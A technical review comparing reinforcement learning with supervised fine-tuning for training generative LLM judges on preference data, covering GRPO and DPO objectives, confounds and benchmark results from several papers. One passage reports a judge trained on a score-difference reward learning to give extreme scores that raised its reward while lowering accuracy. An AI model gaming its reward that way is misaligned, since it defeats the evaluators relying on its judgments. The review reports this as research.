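# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for generative judges trained on the same preference data

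## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and some candidate responses, writes a critique of them, and then gives a verdict on which response is better. Developers usually start from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and train it on preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce existing judgments. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the judge write its own judgments and rewards those whose verdict matches the label. Several research groups report that RL produces more accurate judges, but the training runs they compare often differ in more than the training method, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from RL.

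*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a judgment. The prompt asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, including painful red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss. Response B explains the disorder, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor. The judge first writes a rubric that weights accuracy at 40 percent, comprehensiveness at 30, clarity at 20 and helpfulness at 10. It then rejects skin lesions and vision loss as not typical of the disease, rates B more accurate, and ends with the verdict "B", which matches the label. Everything before the verdict is the rationale. Retinal damage is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, so one of the judge's two criticisms is doubtful, but the judgment would still earn the full reward if the reward depended only on the verdict.

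Generative judges can supply the reward signal while another model trains, check or rank outputs at inference time, and score models in final evaluations, according to *J1*, a paper from Meta (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The older tool for the first two jobs is the scalar reward model, which outputs a number without an explanation.

### The training objectives

Let $c$ be the prompt and its two responses, $l$ the label, and $\pi_\theta(j \mid c)$ the probability that a judge with parameters $\theta$ gives to the judgment $j$. The goal of every method is for the verdict in $j$ to equal $l$ as often as possible. The training objectives differ in which text they train on and how much weight they give it.

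Answer-only SFT drops the rationale and trains on the correct verdict alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \pi_\theta(l \mid c)$$

Rationale SFT trains on a written rationale $r$ followed by the verdict. The loss is a sum over all tokens of that text, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid c) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(l \mid c, r)$$

Most of the pairwise judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained settled at around 500 tokens of reasoning, and a verdict takes only a few, so in a target of that length nearly every term in the loss belongs to the first part, the wording of the rationale. The loss is the same whether a stronger model or the judge itself writes $r$. In distillation, which *RM-R1* uses, a stronger model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is given the label and instructed to justify it. In rejection-sampled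 SFT, the judge writes many rationales and the developers keep those that end in the correct verdict.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a good and a bad output for the same input. For a judge, those are two judgments of one preference pair: $j^+$, which ends in the correct verdict, and $j^-$, which ends in the wrong one. Applied to them, the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reads

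$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^- \mid c)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the judge, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained judge may drift from that copy. The gradient raises the probability of $j^+$ and lowers that of $j^-$, with more force when the judge currently favours the wrong one relative to the reference. The developers collect both judgments before the update begins, which is why people call the method offline.

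Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples as it goes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. For each preference pair the current judge writes a group of $G$ judgments. With a verdict reward, judgment $i$ earns $R_i = 1$ if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

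and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is token $t$'s current probability divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by much more than a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ based on one batch. The last term, a KL divergence, penalises distance from the reference model. If the judge takes one update step per batch, $\rho$ equals 1, the clipping has no effect, and the update changes each sampled token's log-probability in proportion to the advantage of the judgment that contains it.

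### One GRPO update by hand

Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of one preference pair and six of them pick the labelled response. The mean reward is $6/8 = 0.75$. For rewards of 1 and 0 with $k$ successes the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, here $\sqrt{6 \times 2}/8 \approx 0.433$. So

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

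The update pushes up every token in the six correct judgments with weight 0.58 and pushes down every token in the two incorrect ones with three times that weight. All tokens in a judgment share one advantage, so a bad argument in a judgment with the right verdict gets the same push as a good one. If bad arguments lead to wrong verdicts more often than good ones do, they receive a lower advantage on average over many samples. Otherwise, a reward based only on the verdict can't distinguish them from good arguments.

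Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and division by length, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the correct outputs and that of the incorrect ones. The standard deviation therefore measures how strongly a preference pair affects the update. It is 0.5 when the eight judgments split four to four, 0.433 in the example, 0.33 at seven to one, and zero when they all agree.

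If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every judgment gets the same reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Each reward then equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the label has no effect on the judge. Only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the judge back towards the reference model.

If a single judgment is correct with probability $p$, all $G$ verdicts agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $G = 8$, this is about 10 percent at $p = 0.75$ and 66 percent at $p = 0.95$. A judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, so a decent starting model is nearly always right on many preference pairs. Those pairs contribute very little to RL training, which depends mainly on the pairs where the judge's verdicts vary.

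Developers have found ways to deal with groups that give no training signal. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system for mathematics, discards every prompt whose 16 sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding that step raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model on preferences about emotion in multimodal data, manually adds the correct output to all-wrong groups and gives it a positive advantage. This is close to using a supervised example inside an RL update, so the distinction between the two methods is not always clear.

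*J1* uses reward values of 1 and 0, while *RM-R1* uses +1 and −1, but both schemes give the same advantages. Subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. With six of eight correct, the second scheme has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages are $(1 - 0.5)/0.866 \approx +0.58$ and $(-1 - 0.5)/0.866 \approx -1.73$, the same as with 1 and 0. If two runs differ only in this respect and still score differently on a benchmark, the gap is presumably due to noise or some detail of the implementation. Adding a third reward value, such as a bonus for correct formatting, does change the advantages, as does rewarding the judge only if it also gets the same pair right with the responses swapped.

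### Where rationale SFT pushes and GRPO does not

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of these methods in the same form, as a sum of token log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. For GRPO it is the advantage plus a small term from the KL penalty, and it can be negative.

If the judge already gets a preference pair right eight times out of eight, GRPO does not update it on that pair. Rationale SFT still raises the likelihood of every token in the target. A token's gradient shrinks as the judge assigns that token a higher probability, so SFT barely changes a judge that already writes like its teacher. But a judge that reaches the right verdict in different words will assign low probability to much of the teacher's wording, and SFT keeps changing it to match. That may teach a useful habit, such as writing a rubric first, or it may just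 teach a style.

When the judge's verdict on a pair disagrees with the label every time, SFT can still train on a judgment that matches the label, but GRPO gets no training signal. This clearly favors SFT if the label is right and the judge lacks some piece of knowledge. If the label is wrong, it favors GRPO. A judge that consistently picks the better response then has all eight verdicts marked incorrect, which has no effect on GRPO training, while SFT trains on a rationale written to defend the mistake. Which case is more common depends on the data set.

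| Objective | Text it trains on | Weight on that text | Pair the judge always gets right | Pair it always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | the correct verdict | 1 | small push, since the verdict is already likely | large push |
| Rationale SFT (distillation) | a teacher's rationale and verdict | 1 | push towards the teacher's wording | push towards the teacher's judgment |
| Rejection-sampled SFT | the judge's own correct judgments | 1 | push towards its own samples | no text to train on |
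| DPO on the judge's own samples | one stored correct and one stored incorrect judgment | positive and negative, larger when the judge ranks them wrongly | no incorrect judgment to use | no correct judgment to use |
| GRPO with a verdict reward | fresh samples, correct and incorrect | the advantage | no push from the label | no push from the label |

Between the second row and the last, the judge itself replaces a teacher as the writer of the text, the text is fresh instead of stored, and wrong judgments start to count against the judge. *DeepSeekMath* tried to separate some of these changes on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. Rejection-sampled SFT did better with fresh samples than with stored ones, mostly late in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO then beat the fresh-sample version, which the paper attributes to weighting samples positively or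 negatively by varying amounts. But the reward source also differed in that second comparison, since GRPO used a trained reward model and SFT used a rule that checked the answer, so the evidence for negative weights is less clean than the evidence for fresh sampling.

### What else can differ between two arms

A fair comparison must start both methods from the same base model, not just from models of the same size. Chen and colleagues start some of their judges from Qwen-2.5 instruction models and others from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from its R1 reasoning model. An "RL only" arm that starts from one of the DeepSeek versions has already had a lot of supervised training on rationales, even though the arm's description doesn't mention it.

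The number of preference pairs often changes with the method. A common recipe distils on a small subset and then runs RL on the rest. *RM-R1* does this, distilling on 8,700 examples from a much larger training set. Comparing the judge before and after the RL stage then measures the combined effect of RL and a lot of new data. The right control is a second supervised stage on the same extra pairs.

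A language model produces text from left to right, so a judge's rationale can change its verdict only if the rationale comes first. The effect of this ordering is easy to confuse with the effect of the training objective, because RL judges nearly always reason first, while many supervised baselines give a verdict without a rationale.

The source of the rationales also matters. Distillation from a teacher such as o3 gives the judge some information that the preference labels do not contain, whereas a cold-start RL arm, which applies RL directly to the instruction-tuned model, gets only one bit per preference pair. If distillation performs better, the reason may be the teacher rather than the supervised loss. Better performance from cold-start RL would be more impressive because it had less information to learn from.

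Two arms trained on the same data can use very different amounts of compute. Suppose an RL judge writes eight judgments of 500 tokens for each of 22,000 preference pairs. It generates 88 million tokens in one pass over the data, whereas an answer-only SFT arm reads the same pairs and trains on 22,000 short verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, which takes even more compute. There is no agreed way to equalise compute between the arms, and giving the supervised arm more passes may only make it overfit. A fair comparison can at most require that both arms train until they stop improving and that researchers report the compute each used.

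RL results also depend on the training setup. The *DAPO* experiments started from one base model and a plain GRPO setup, which scored 30 on AIME 2024. Changes to clipping, loss averaging, the handling of overlong answers and sampling raised the score to 50. Those are mathematics results, and the gain may well be smaller for judges, but an RL arm can perform poorly because of its settings, just as a supervised baseline can because of a badly chosen learning rate.

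Two differences between judges, the prompt and the sampling at test time, have nothing to do with training. The prompt can contain a good part of a method. The one in *RM-R1* tells the judge to sort each task into "chat" or "reasoning", write a weighted rubric for chat tasks, and solve reasoning tasks itself. A baseline with a plainer prompt lacks these instructions. At test time, a judge can give one answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely token, or it can write 32 judgments and take a majority vote. In *J1*, voting raised overall accuracy on one benchmark by as much as 1.5 points with no further training, so a comparison between a voting judge and a greedy one can be off by about that much.

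### A grid for separating the causes

Two of these differences, the rationale and the objective, get mixed up so often that it helps to lay them out in a grid.

| | Supervised | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | answer-only SFT | verdict reward on a bare verdict |
| Rationale, then verdict | rationale SFT, from a teacher or from the judge itself | GRPO with a verdict reward |

Comparing the cells within a column shows the effect of writing a rationale. Comparing the cells within a row shows the effect of the objective if everything in the previous section stays fixed, which makes it a matched comparison. The top-left and bottom-right cells differ in both respects, so the gain from one to the other can't be divided between the rationale and the objective unless the study also includes one of the other two cells.

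In the top row, the two objectives are almost the same. A bare verdict has only two possible values. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge gives the verdict labelled correct. For a single preference pair, SFT and GRPO both raise the log-odds of that verdict and differ only in how strongly they push. The strength is $1-p$ for SFT and, by the formula that Bay and Yearick use, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO with a large group. At $p = 0.05$ these are 0.95 and 0.22, and at $p = 0.95$ they are 0.05 and 0.22. So answer-only SFT pushes hardest on pairs where the judge confidently contradicts the label, including mislabelled pairs, and GRPO pushes hardest on pairs where $p$ is near 0.5. Neither can find better reasoning, because the judge outputs only a verdict. If the benefit of RL comes from finding better rationales, it should appear in the bottom row and mostly disappear in the top one.

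In the bottom left cell, who wrote the training text matters a lot. Rejection-sampled SFT is the supervised method most similar to GRPO, because both train on the judge's own writing and use the preference label only to check the verdict. Distillation is less similar, because it trains on text written by another model.

### Measures and benchmarks

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Its weakness is that many judges favour the first response, or the second, regardless of content. To account for this, position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge gives the right verdict in both orders. The rate of verdict flips is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different response when the order is reversed. For judges that score each response separately, Whitehouse and colleagues count ties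 instead of flips.

Chance level depends on the measure. A judge that tosses a coin scores 50 percent on ordinary accuracy and 25 percent on position-consistent accuracy, and it changes its verdict half the time when the responses are swapped. A judge that always picks the first response also scores 50 percent on ordinary accuracy if the order is random, but zero on position-consistent accuracy. Real models can also favor one position. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any judge training, on the JudgeBench benchmark. It scored 67.4 percent in one order and 42.3 percent in the other, and it got only 32.3 percent of the pairs right in both.

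Six benchmarks recur in the experiments that compare SFT with RL:

- RewardBench has about 3,000 preference pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench has about 4,000 samples and tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and resists being swayed by style.
- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness over dozens of everyday kinds of task. It asks judges to compare pairs and also to find the best response in a longer list.
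- JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in the version whose responses all come from GPT-4o. *J1* reports position-consistent accuracy on it.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models. The other contains 12,700 response pairs from tests with checkable answers, such as MATH and GPQA.
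- PandaLM's test set holds about a thousand comparisons labelled by human annotators, who could also call a tie.

A small gain is weaker evidence on a small benchmark. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, a score near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about five points either way, while on the 12,700 pairs of PPE's second part the margin is under one point. Comparing two judges on the same items narrows the margin somewhat because their errors overlap, but a two-point lead on JudgeBench is still weak evidence. These margins also exclude variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the runs. In the *J1* experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues used overall accuracy on RewardBench to choose which model to report, so their RewardBench scores will tend to overstate the chosen model's accuracy. Scores on the other benchmarks are less affected by this selection.

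## Supervised, offline and online training on one data set: Generative Reward Models and Think-J

GRPO differs from rejection-sampled SFT in two ways that researchers can study separately. It learns from wrong judgments as well as right ones, and it samples new judgments throughout training. DPO also learns from both right and wrong judgments, but its samples can come from any source, according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), so they don't have to be generated during training. Comparing rejection-sampled SFT with DPO therefore shows what the wrong judgments add, and comparing DPO with GRPO shows roughly what sampling new judgments during training adds. *Generative Reward Models* makes the first comparison for judges, and *Think-J* makes both.

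### Training a judge on its own rationales

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, started every arm from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate judges on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 preference pairs about general instruction following, and on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. Their recipe adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. They split each data set into thirds and ran one round of training on each third:

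1. The current judge writes a rationale and a verdict for the preference pairs in that third.
2. The supervised arm fine-tunes the judge on the judgments with the right verdict.
3. The DPO arm trains the judge on a right and a wrong judgment of the same preference pair.
4. The updated judge moves on to the next third.

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an offline algorithm that keeps refreshing its data is effectively online. By that standard, the DPO arm is partly online. But the supervised arm refreshes its data at the same points, so any difference between them can't be due to the refresh schedule.

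Mahan and colleagues write that they sampled each preference pair only once. Taken literally, that gives one judgment per pair, but DPO needs two, and they don't explain where the other came from. The DPO arm may therefore have trained on a different number of preference pairs from the supervised arm.

The table gives accuracy in percent when each judge writes a single judgment. The label-guided rows come from a third arm, in which a model that was given the label wrote the rationales for SFT.

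| Training data | Training method | Same data set, round 1 | Same data set, round 3 | RewardBench, round 1 | RewardBench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | rejection-sampled SFT | 67.4 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 69.3 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT on label-guided rationales | 70.9 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 67.6 |
| UltraInteract | rejection-sampled SFT | 72.3 | 78.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
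| UltraInteract | DPO | 82.2 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| UltraInteract | SFT on label-guided rationales | 84.3 | 90.4 | 67.0 | 58.2 |

Round 1 is the cleanest comparison of SFT with DPO, because both trained on samples from the same untrained judge. Training on wrong judgments as well as right ones, as DPO does, added 1.9 points on UltraFeedback and 9.9 on UltraInteract. On RewardBench, which is out of distribution for both data sets, it added 2.2 and 0.8 points respectively. In later rounds each method samples from its own updated judge, so the better judge also gets better data. By round 3, DPO led by 6.0 and 7.5 points in distribution and by 3.8 and 3.9 on RewardBench.

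A majority vote over 32 judgments widens the gaps. On UltraFeedback, the untrained judge scored 67.8 percent with voting, the supervised judge 67.4 and the DPO judge 73.6, so three rounds of rejection-sampled SFT did not improve the score. On UltraInteract, the same judges scored 68.8, 80.1 and 90.2 percent, so SFT did improve the score there, but only by about half as much as DPO.

In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B is a sentence that names three animals. The untrained judge picks B because it is more detailed. The DPO judge also mentions the extra detail, but then points out that the user asked for two species and picks A.

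The scores are now mostly of historical interest because they come from a small 2024 model. The comparison is still useful because both arms use the same base model, data source, prompt and learning rate.

### Why the wrong judgments might help

A short calculation shows that wrong judgments don't point the update in a new direction. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict on a preference pair. This is the sum of $\pi_\theta(j \mid c)$ over all judgments $j$ with the right verdict. Differentiating the sum gives the average gradient of the right judgments, and the same step for the wrong ones, whose probabilities sum to $1-p$, gives theirs:

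$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(j \mid c) \,\big|\, \text{right}\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(j \mid c) \,\big|\, \text{wrong}\big] = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

If the samples are fresh, raising the probability of right judgments and lowering that of wrong ones both increase $p$ on average. Subtracting the average gradient over wrong judgments from the average over right ones gives $\nabla p / (p(1-p))$. This is $1/(1-p)$ times the gradient from right judgments alone, or about 3.3 times at $p = 0.7$.

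But real batches are noisy. Most of the words in a judgment have little to do with the verdict, because the judge restates the question, summarises both responses and follows a format. Rejection-sampled SFT raises the probability of all this text. When training contrasts a right and a wrong judgment of the same preference pair, much of this text appears in both and roughly cancels, so more of the update goes to the part of the argument where they differ. The calculation also holds only at the start of training. Mahan and colleagues made three passes over each batch of UltraFeedback judgments, and by the third pass SFT was probably fitting the wording of the stored text more than improving accuracy.

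On UltraFeedback, answer-only SFT reached about 73 to 74 percent, level with DPO and much better than rejection-sampled SFT. This may be because raising the probability of the right verdict automatically lowers that of the wrong one, whereas rationale SFT mostly trains the wording of the argument.

DPO did outperform answer-only SFT on data outside the training set. Among judges trained on UltraInteract, the DPO judge scored 87.2 percent on RewardBench's reasoning category, against 70.8 for answer-only SFT and 76.6 for the untrained judge. On the other categories, the DPO judge scored 75.0, three points below the untrained judge. Because the DPO judge also writes a rationale and the answer-only judge doesn't, we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from the objective and how much from reasoning before answering.

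### Who writes the rationales

SFT on label-guided rationales matched or beat DPO in distribution, even though it used no wrong judgments. But its RewardBench accuracy fell with every round, to 58.2 percent for the judge trained on UltraInteract. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would write by itself, so it learned to handle familiar prompts but failed on new ones. That is plausible, but this arm also used a learning rate of 2e-5, twenty times the rate in the other two arms, and a high learning rate can also damage a model's general ability. Rejection-sampled SFT used the lower rate and may have changed the judge too little to show what the method can do.

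A further experiment kept the supervised loss and changed only the source of the rationales. When GPT-4 wrote all of them, the judge scored 62.6 percent on UltraFeedback and 70.5 percent on RewardBench. When GPT-4 wrote them only for round 1 and the judge wrote its own afterwards, the scores after round 3 were 71.7 and 78.3 percent. Switching to the judge's own rationales thus added 9.1 and 7.8 points, more than DPO gained over SFT on the same data. But when Llama-3.1-70B wrote the round 1 rationales, the judge's RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1 to 63.4 percent over the two rounds in which it trained on its own. Training on fresh samples from the judge can evidently help a lot even without negative examples, but the results are too erratic to tell when it will.

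### Think-J adds an online arm

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Alibaba and Nanjing University, compares supervised, offline and online training on the same preference data. A revised version, *Think-J* (2026), appeared at the AAAI conference. The main comparisons start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judges were trained on either HelpSteer2-Preference (about 9,800 examples) or HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences from Anthropic.

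Before the offline and online training, Huang and colleagues used 707 preference pairs to teach the judge to reason. They took 10,000 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, had the judge models evaluate each one three times, and kept the 1,496 with at least one wrong verdict. They then removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, which left 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a judgment for each pair, consisting of a long chain of reasoning and then a short explanation. Huang and colleagues deleted the chain of reasoning and fine-tuned the judge on the explanation and verdict.

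For offline training, Think-J also uses a critic, a second model trained on the same 707 examples to write a rationale for a given verdict on two responses. The judge writes one judgment for each preference pair. If its verdict is right, the judgment becomes the positive example, and the critic writes a rationale for the wrong verdict as the negative. If its verdict is wrong, the judgment becomes the negative, and the critic writes the positive. The judge then trains on the sum of the DPO loss and the SFT loss on the positive.

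Unlike GRPO, the offline arm can learn from preference pairs on which the judge always gives the same verdict, because the critic writes a judgment that reaches the opposite one. But many negatives are arguments that a different model was asked to write, so they may not resemble the judge's own mistakes.

The online arm uses GRPO with eight judgments per preference pair. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while a badly formatted output loses up to half a point. A third reward term depends on how strongly the judge prefers its choice, but its weight was zero in the best runs of both small models.

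| Training on HelpSteer2-Preference | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| None, rationale then verdict | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| SFT on the 707 examples only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Answer-only SFT | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Rationale SFT on correct judgments | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Offline, right and wrong samples from the judge | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Offline, with the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
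| Offline, with the critic, no SFT loss | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Online, PPO | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Online, Reinforce++ | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Scalar classifier | 83.9 | 77.3 |

All figures are overall RewardBench scores. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older online method that trains an extra model to predict the reward. Reinforce++ is also online but doesn't use this extra model.

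The arms share base models and preference data, and Huang and colleagues mixed the 707 examples into every training set. The offline and online arms both started from a checkpoint of the judge already trained on those examples. The SFT arms probably started from the plain instruction model instead, since otherwise there would be little reason to mix the examples in.

### Separating negatives from fresh samples

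The rationale SFT judge trained on the same critic-built data as the offline judge, but only on the correct judgments. Adding the wrong ones through DPO raised the score by 8.4 points on Llama and 3.5 on Qwen. Without the SFT loss, the gains were still 6.4 and 2.7. On both base models, the SFT judge scored slightly below the judge trained on only the 707 examples, so supervised training on the correct judgments brought no measurable improvement, as with UltraFeedback in the earlier study. The training settings also differed, with SFT running for three epochs at a learning rate of 5e-6 and offline training for two epochs at 1e-6.

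Moving from critic-guided offline training to GRPO added another 0.9 points on Llama and 2.0 on Qwen. A RewardBench score near 84 percent has a margin of error of at least 1.3 points, before counting variation between training runs, so the Llama gain could easily be due to chance. The largest gain was in safety for Llama (87.4 to 90.3) and in hard chat for Qwen (74.2 to 78.6). Qwen's reasoning score did not change.

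A closer test of fresh sampling compares GRPO with the offline arm in which the judge itself produced both the right and wrong judgments, so no critic is involved. GRPO scored 2.9 points higher on Llama and 3.6 higher on Qwen. This gap probably still overstates the benefit of fresh sampling, because GRPO also trained on far more text. With the settings that Huang and colleagues list, ten epochs and eight judgments per preference pair, GRPO uses about 790,000 judgments, while one round of critic-guided training uses about 20,000. An offline arm with eight stored judgments per pair and the same number of updates would show how much of the gain comes from sampling during training and how much from having more samples.

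In both versions of *Think-J*, the PPO and rationale SFT rows for Qwen are identical in all four RewardBench categories and overall, so one of them is probably a copying error. If the SFT row is wrong, the 3.5-point gain from negatives on Qwen has no basis, but the Llama gain is unaffected.

On Qwen, answer-only SFT outperformed rationale SFT, reaching 83.5 percent, slightly above critic-guided offline training and only 1.8 points below GRPO. On Llama, answer-only SFT scored just 54.6 percent, with safety and reasoning scores below 50, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the objective. Since RL's gain on Qwen is 1.8 points over answer-only SFT but 5.5 over rationale SFT, anyone quoting the gain from this study should specify which SFT method they mean.

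On HH-RLHF, Huang and colleagues report only the better of the offline and online judges in their main comparison. It scored 81.1 percent on Llama and 82.0 on Qwen, compared with 72.2 and 79.7 for rationale SFT and 72.2 and 77.0 for answer-only SFT. The 81.1 presumably came from GRPO, because in a separate experiment on Llama, three rounds of offline training with refreshed data raised the score only from 77.3 to 78.9. On HelpSteer2, the same three rounds scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2, so refreshing the data gave no improvement there.

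### When offline training wins

GRPO's small lead depends on several choices unrelated to whether samples are fresh, most clearly the form of the initial rationales. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues also initialised Llama with R1's full reasoning instead of the short explanations. Offline training then reached 81.4 percent and online training 78.7. With the short explanations, offline training reached 83.2 percent and online training 84.1. With no initialisation, offline training scored 79.1 percent and online training 80.8. The conference version leaves out the full-reasoning result.

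The format penalty affects accuracy more than the choice between the two methods does. When Huang and colleagues removed it, GRPO's accuracy fell to 80.3 on Llama and 81.6 on Qwen, both below critic-guided offline training. They also tried a reward based on the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and its accuracy dropped to 81.3 and 82.0, also below offline training.

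The choice of online algorithm made an even larger difference. On Llama, PPO scored 10.9 points below GRPO and slightly below rationale SFT, even though PPO samples online and learns from wrong judgments. Huang and colleagues think the extra model that predicts rewards made PPO training unstable. In the conference version, they conclude that GRPO with a carefully designed reward is the best practice, and they call iterated offline training cumbersome. Their results support GRPO as the best of the methods they tuned, but a developer without the resources to tune an online run loses little by training offline with a critic.

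The scalar classifier's results are another reason to be cautious about a single benchmark average. With the same preference pairs, it nearly equalled GRPO on Llama but was 8 points behind on Qwen. Huang and colleagues also divided HH-RLHF into four groups by data quality, as measured by an external reward model, and trained a classifier and a Think-J judge on each. On the lower-quality groups, the classifier fell below random guessing, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. Accuracy below chance suggests that many labels in those groups are reversed. GRPO has some protection against that, because it ignores a preference pair when all eight verdicts contradict the label. But this experiment had no SFT judge, so it can't show whether the robustness comes from RL or from writing a rationale. Training also raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge's RewardBench score from 86.5 to 90.5 and its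 RM-Bench score from 68.3 to 79.8, but there was no supervised arm at that size for comparison.

Results from mathematics suggest that the value of training on negatives may be specific to judging. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems with several random seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO scored 58.0 percent, SFT 54.4 and plain DPO 49.8, so DPO, an offline method that learns from wrong answers, did worse than SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored slightly below the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. One plausible reason negatives help more in judging is that a judge has only two possible verdicts, so making it less likely to argue for the wrong response makes it more likely to argue for the right one. A model that learns to avoid one wrong answer to a mathematics problem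 can still give many others.

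## JudgeLRM: reinforcement learning against a judge that scores before it explains

*Generative Reward Models* and *Think-J* each included a supervised judge that wrote its rationale before its verdict. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, compared RL with a supervised judge that gives its scores first and explains them afterwards. Their paper came out in April 2025, and they revised it that August. (The group is separate from the one behind *RM-R1*, whose first author is also called Chen.)

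Both arms start from Qwen2.5 instruction models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and train on the JudgeLM training set, 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 scored two responses to a question. The SFT arm imitates GPT-4's judgments, including the explanations. The RL arm uses cold-start GRPO with eight judgments per example and a single pass over the data. It computes its reward from GPT-4's scores and never trains on the explanations.

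Chen and colleagues test on JudgeLM's and PandaLM's test sets. JudgeLM's has 5,000 examples, again labeled with GPT-4's scores. PandaLM's has human labels, so it tests whether the training transfers to a different source of judgments. The experimental setup lists learning rates, batch size and clipping for the RL runs but no such settings for SFT, so it is hard to tell how well they tuned the SFT baseline.

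### The reward

The RL judge reasons first and then scores each response from 1 to 10. The higher score decides the verdict, and equal scores mean a tie. The reward is a sum of four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{relation}} + r_{\text{absolute}} + r_{\text{confidence}}$$

Let $s_1, s_2$ be the judge's scores and $s_1^*, s_2^*$ GPT-4's.

| Term | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.0 | the tags around the reasoning and the scores are correct and in order |
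| | −0.5 | a score is not a whole number from 1 to 10 |
| | −1.0 | severe formatting errors |
| Relation | 2.0 | the judge's scores imply the same verdict as GPT-4's |
| | −1.5 | otherwise |
| Absolute | 1.0 | both scores equal GPT-4's |
| | 0.6 | the verdict is right and $\lvert s_1-s_1^*\rvert+\lvert s_2-s_2^*\rvert \le 2$ |
| | 0 | otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 | the verdict is right and $\lvert s_1-s_2\rvert \ge \lvert s_1^*-s_2^*\rvert$ |
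| | 0 | otherwise |

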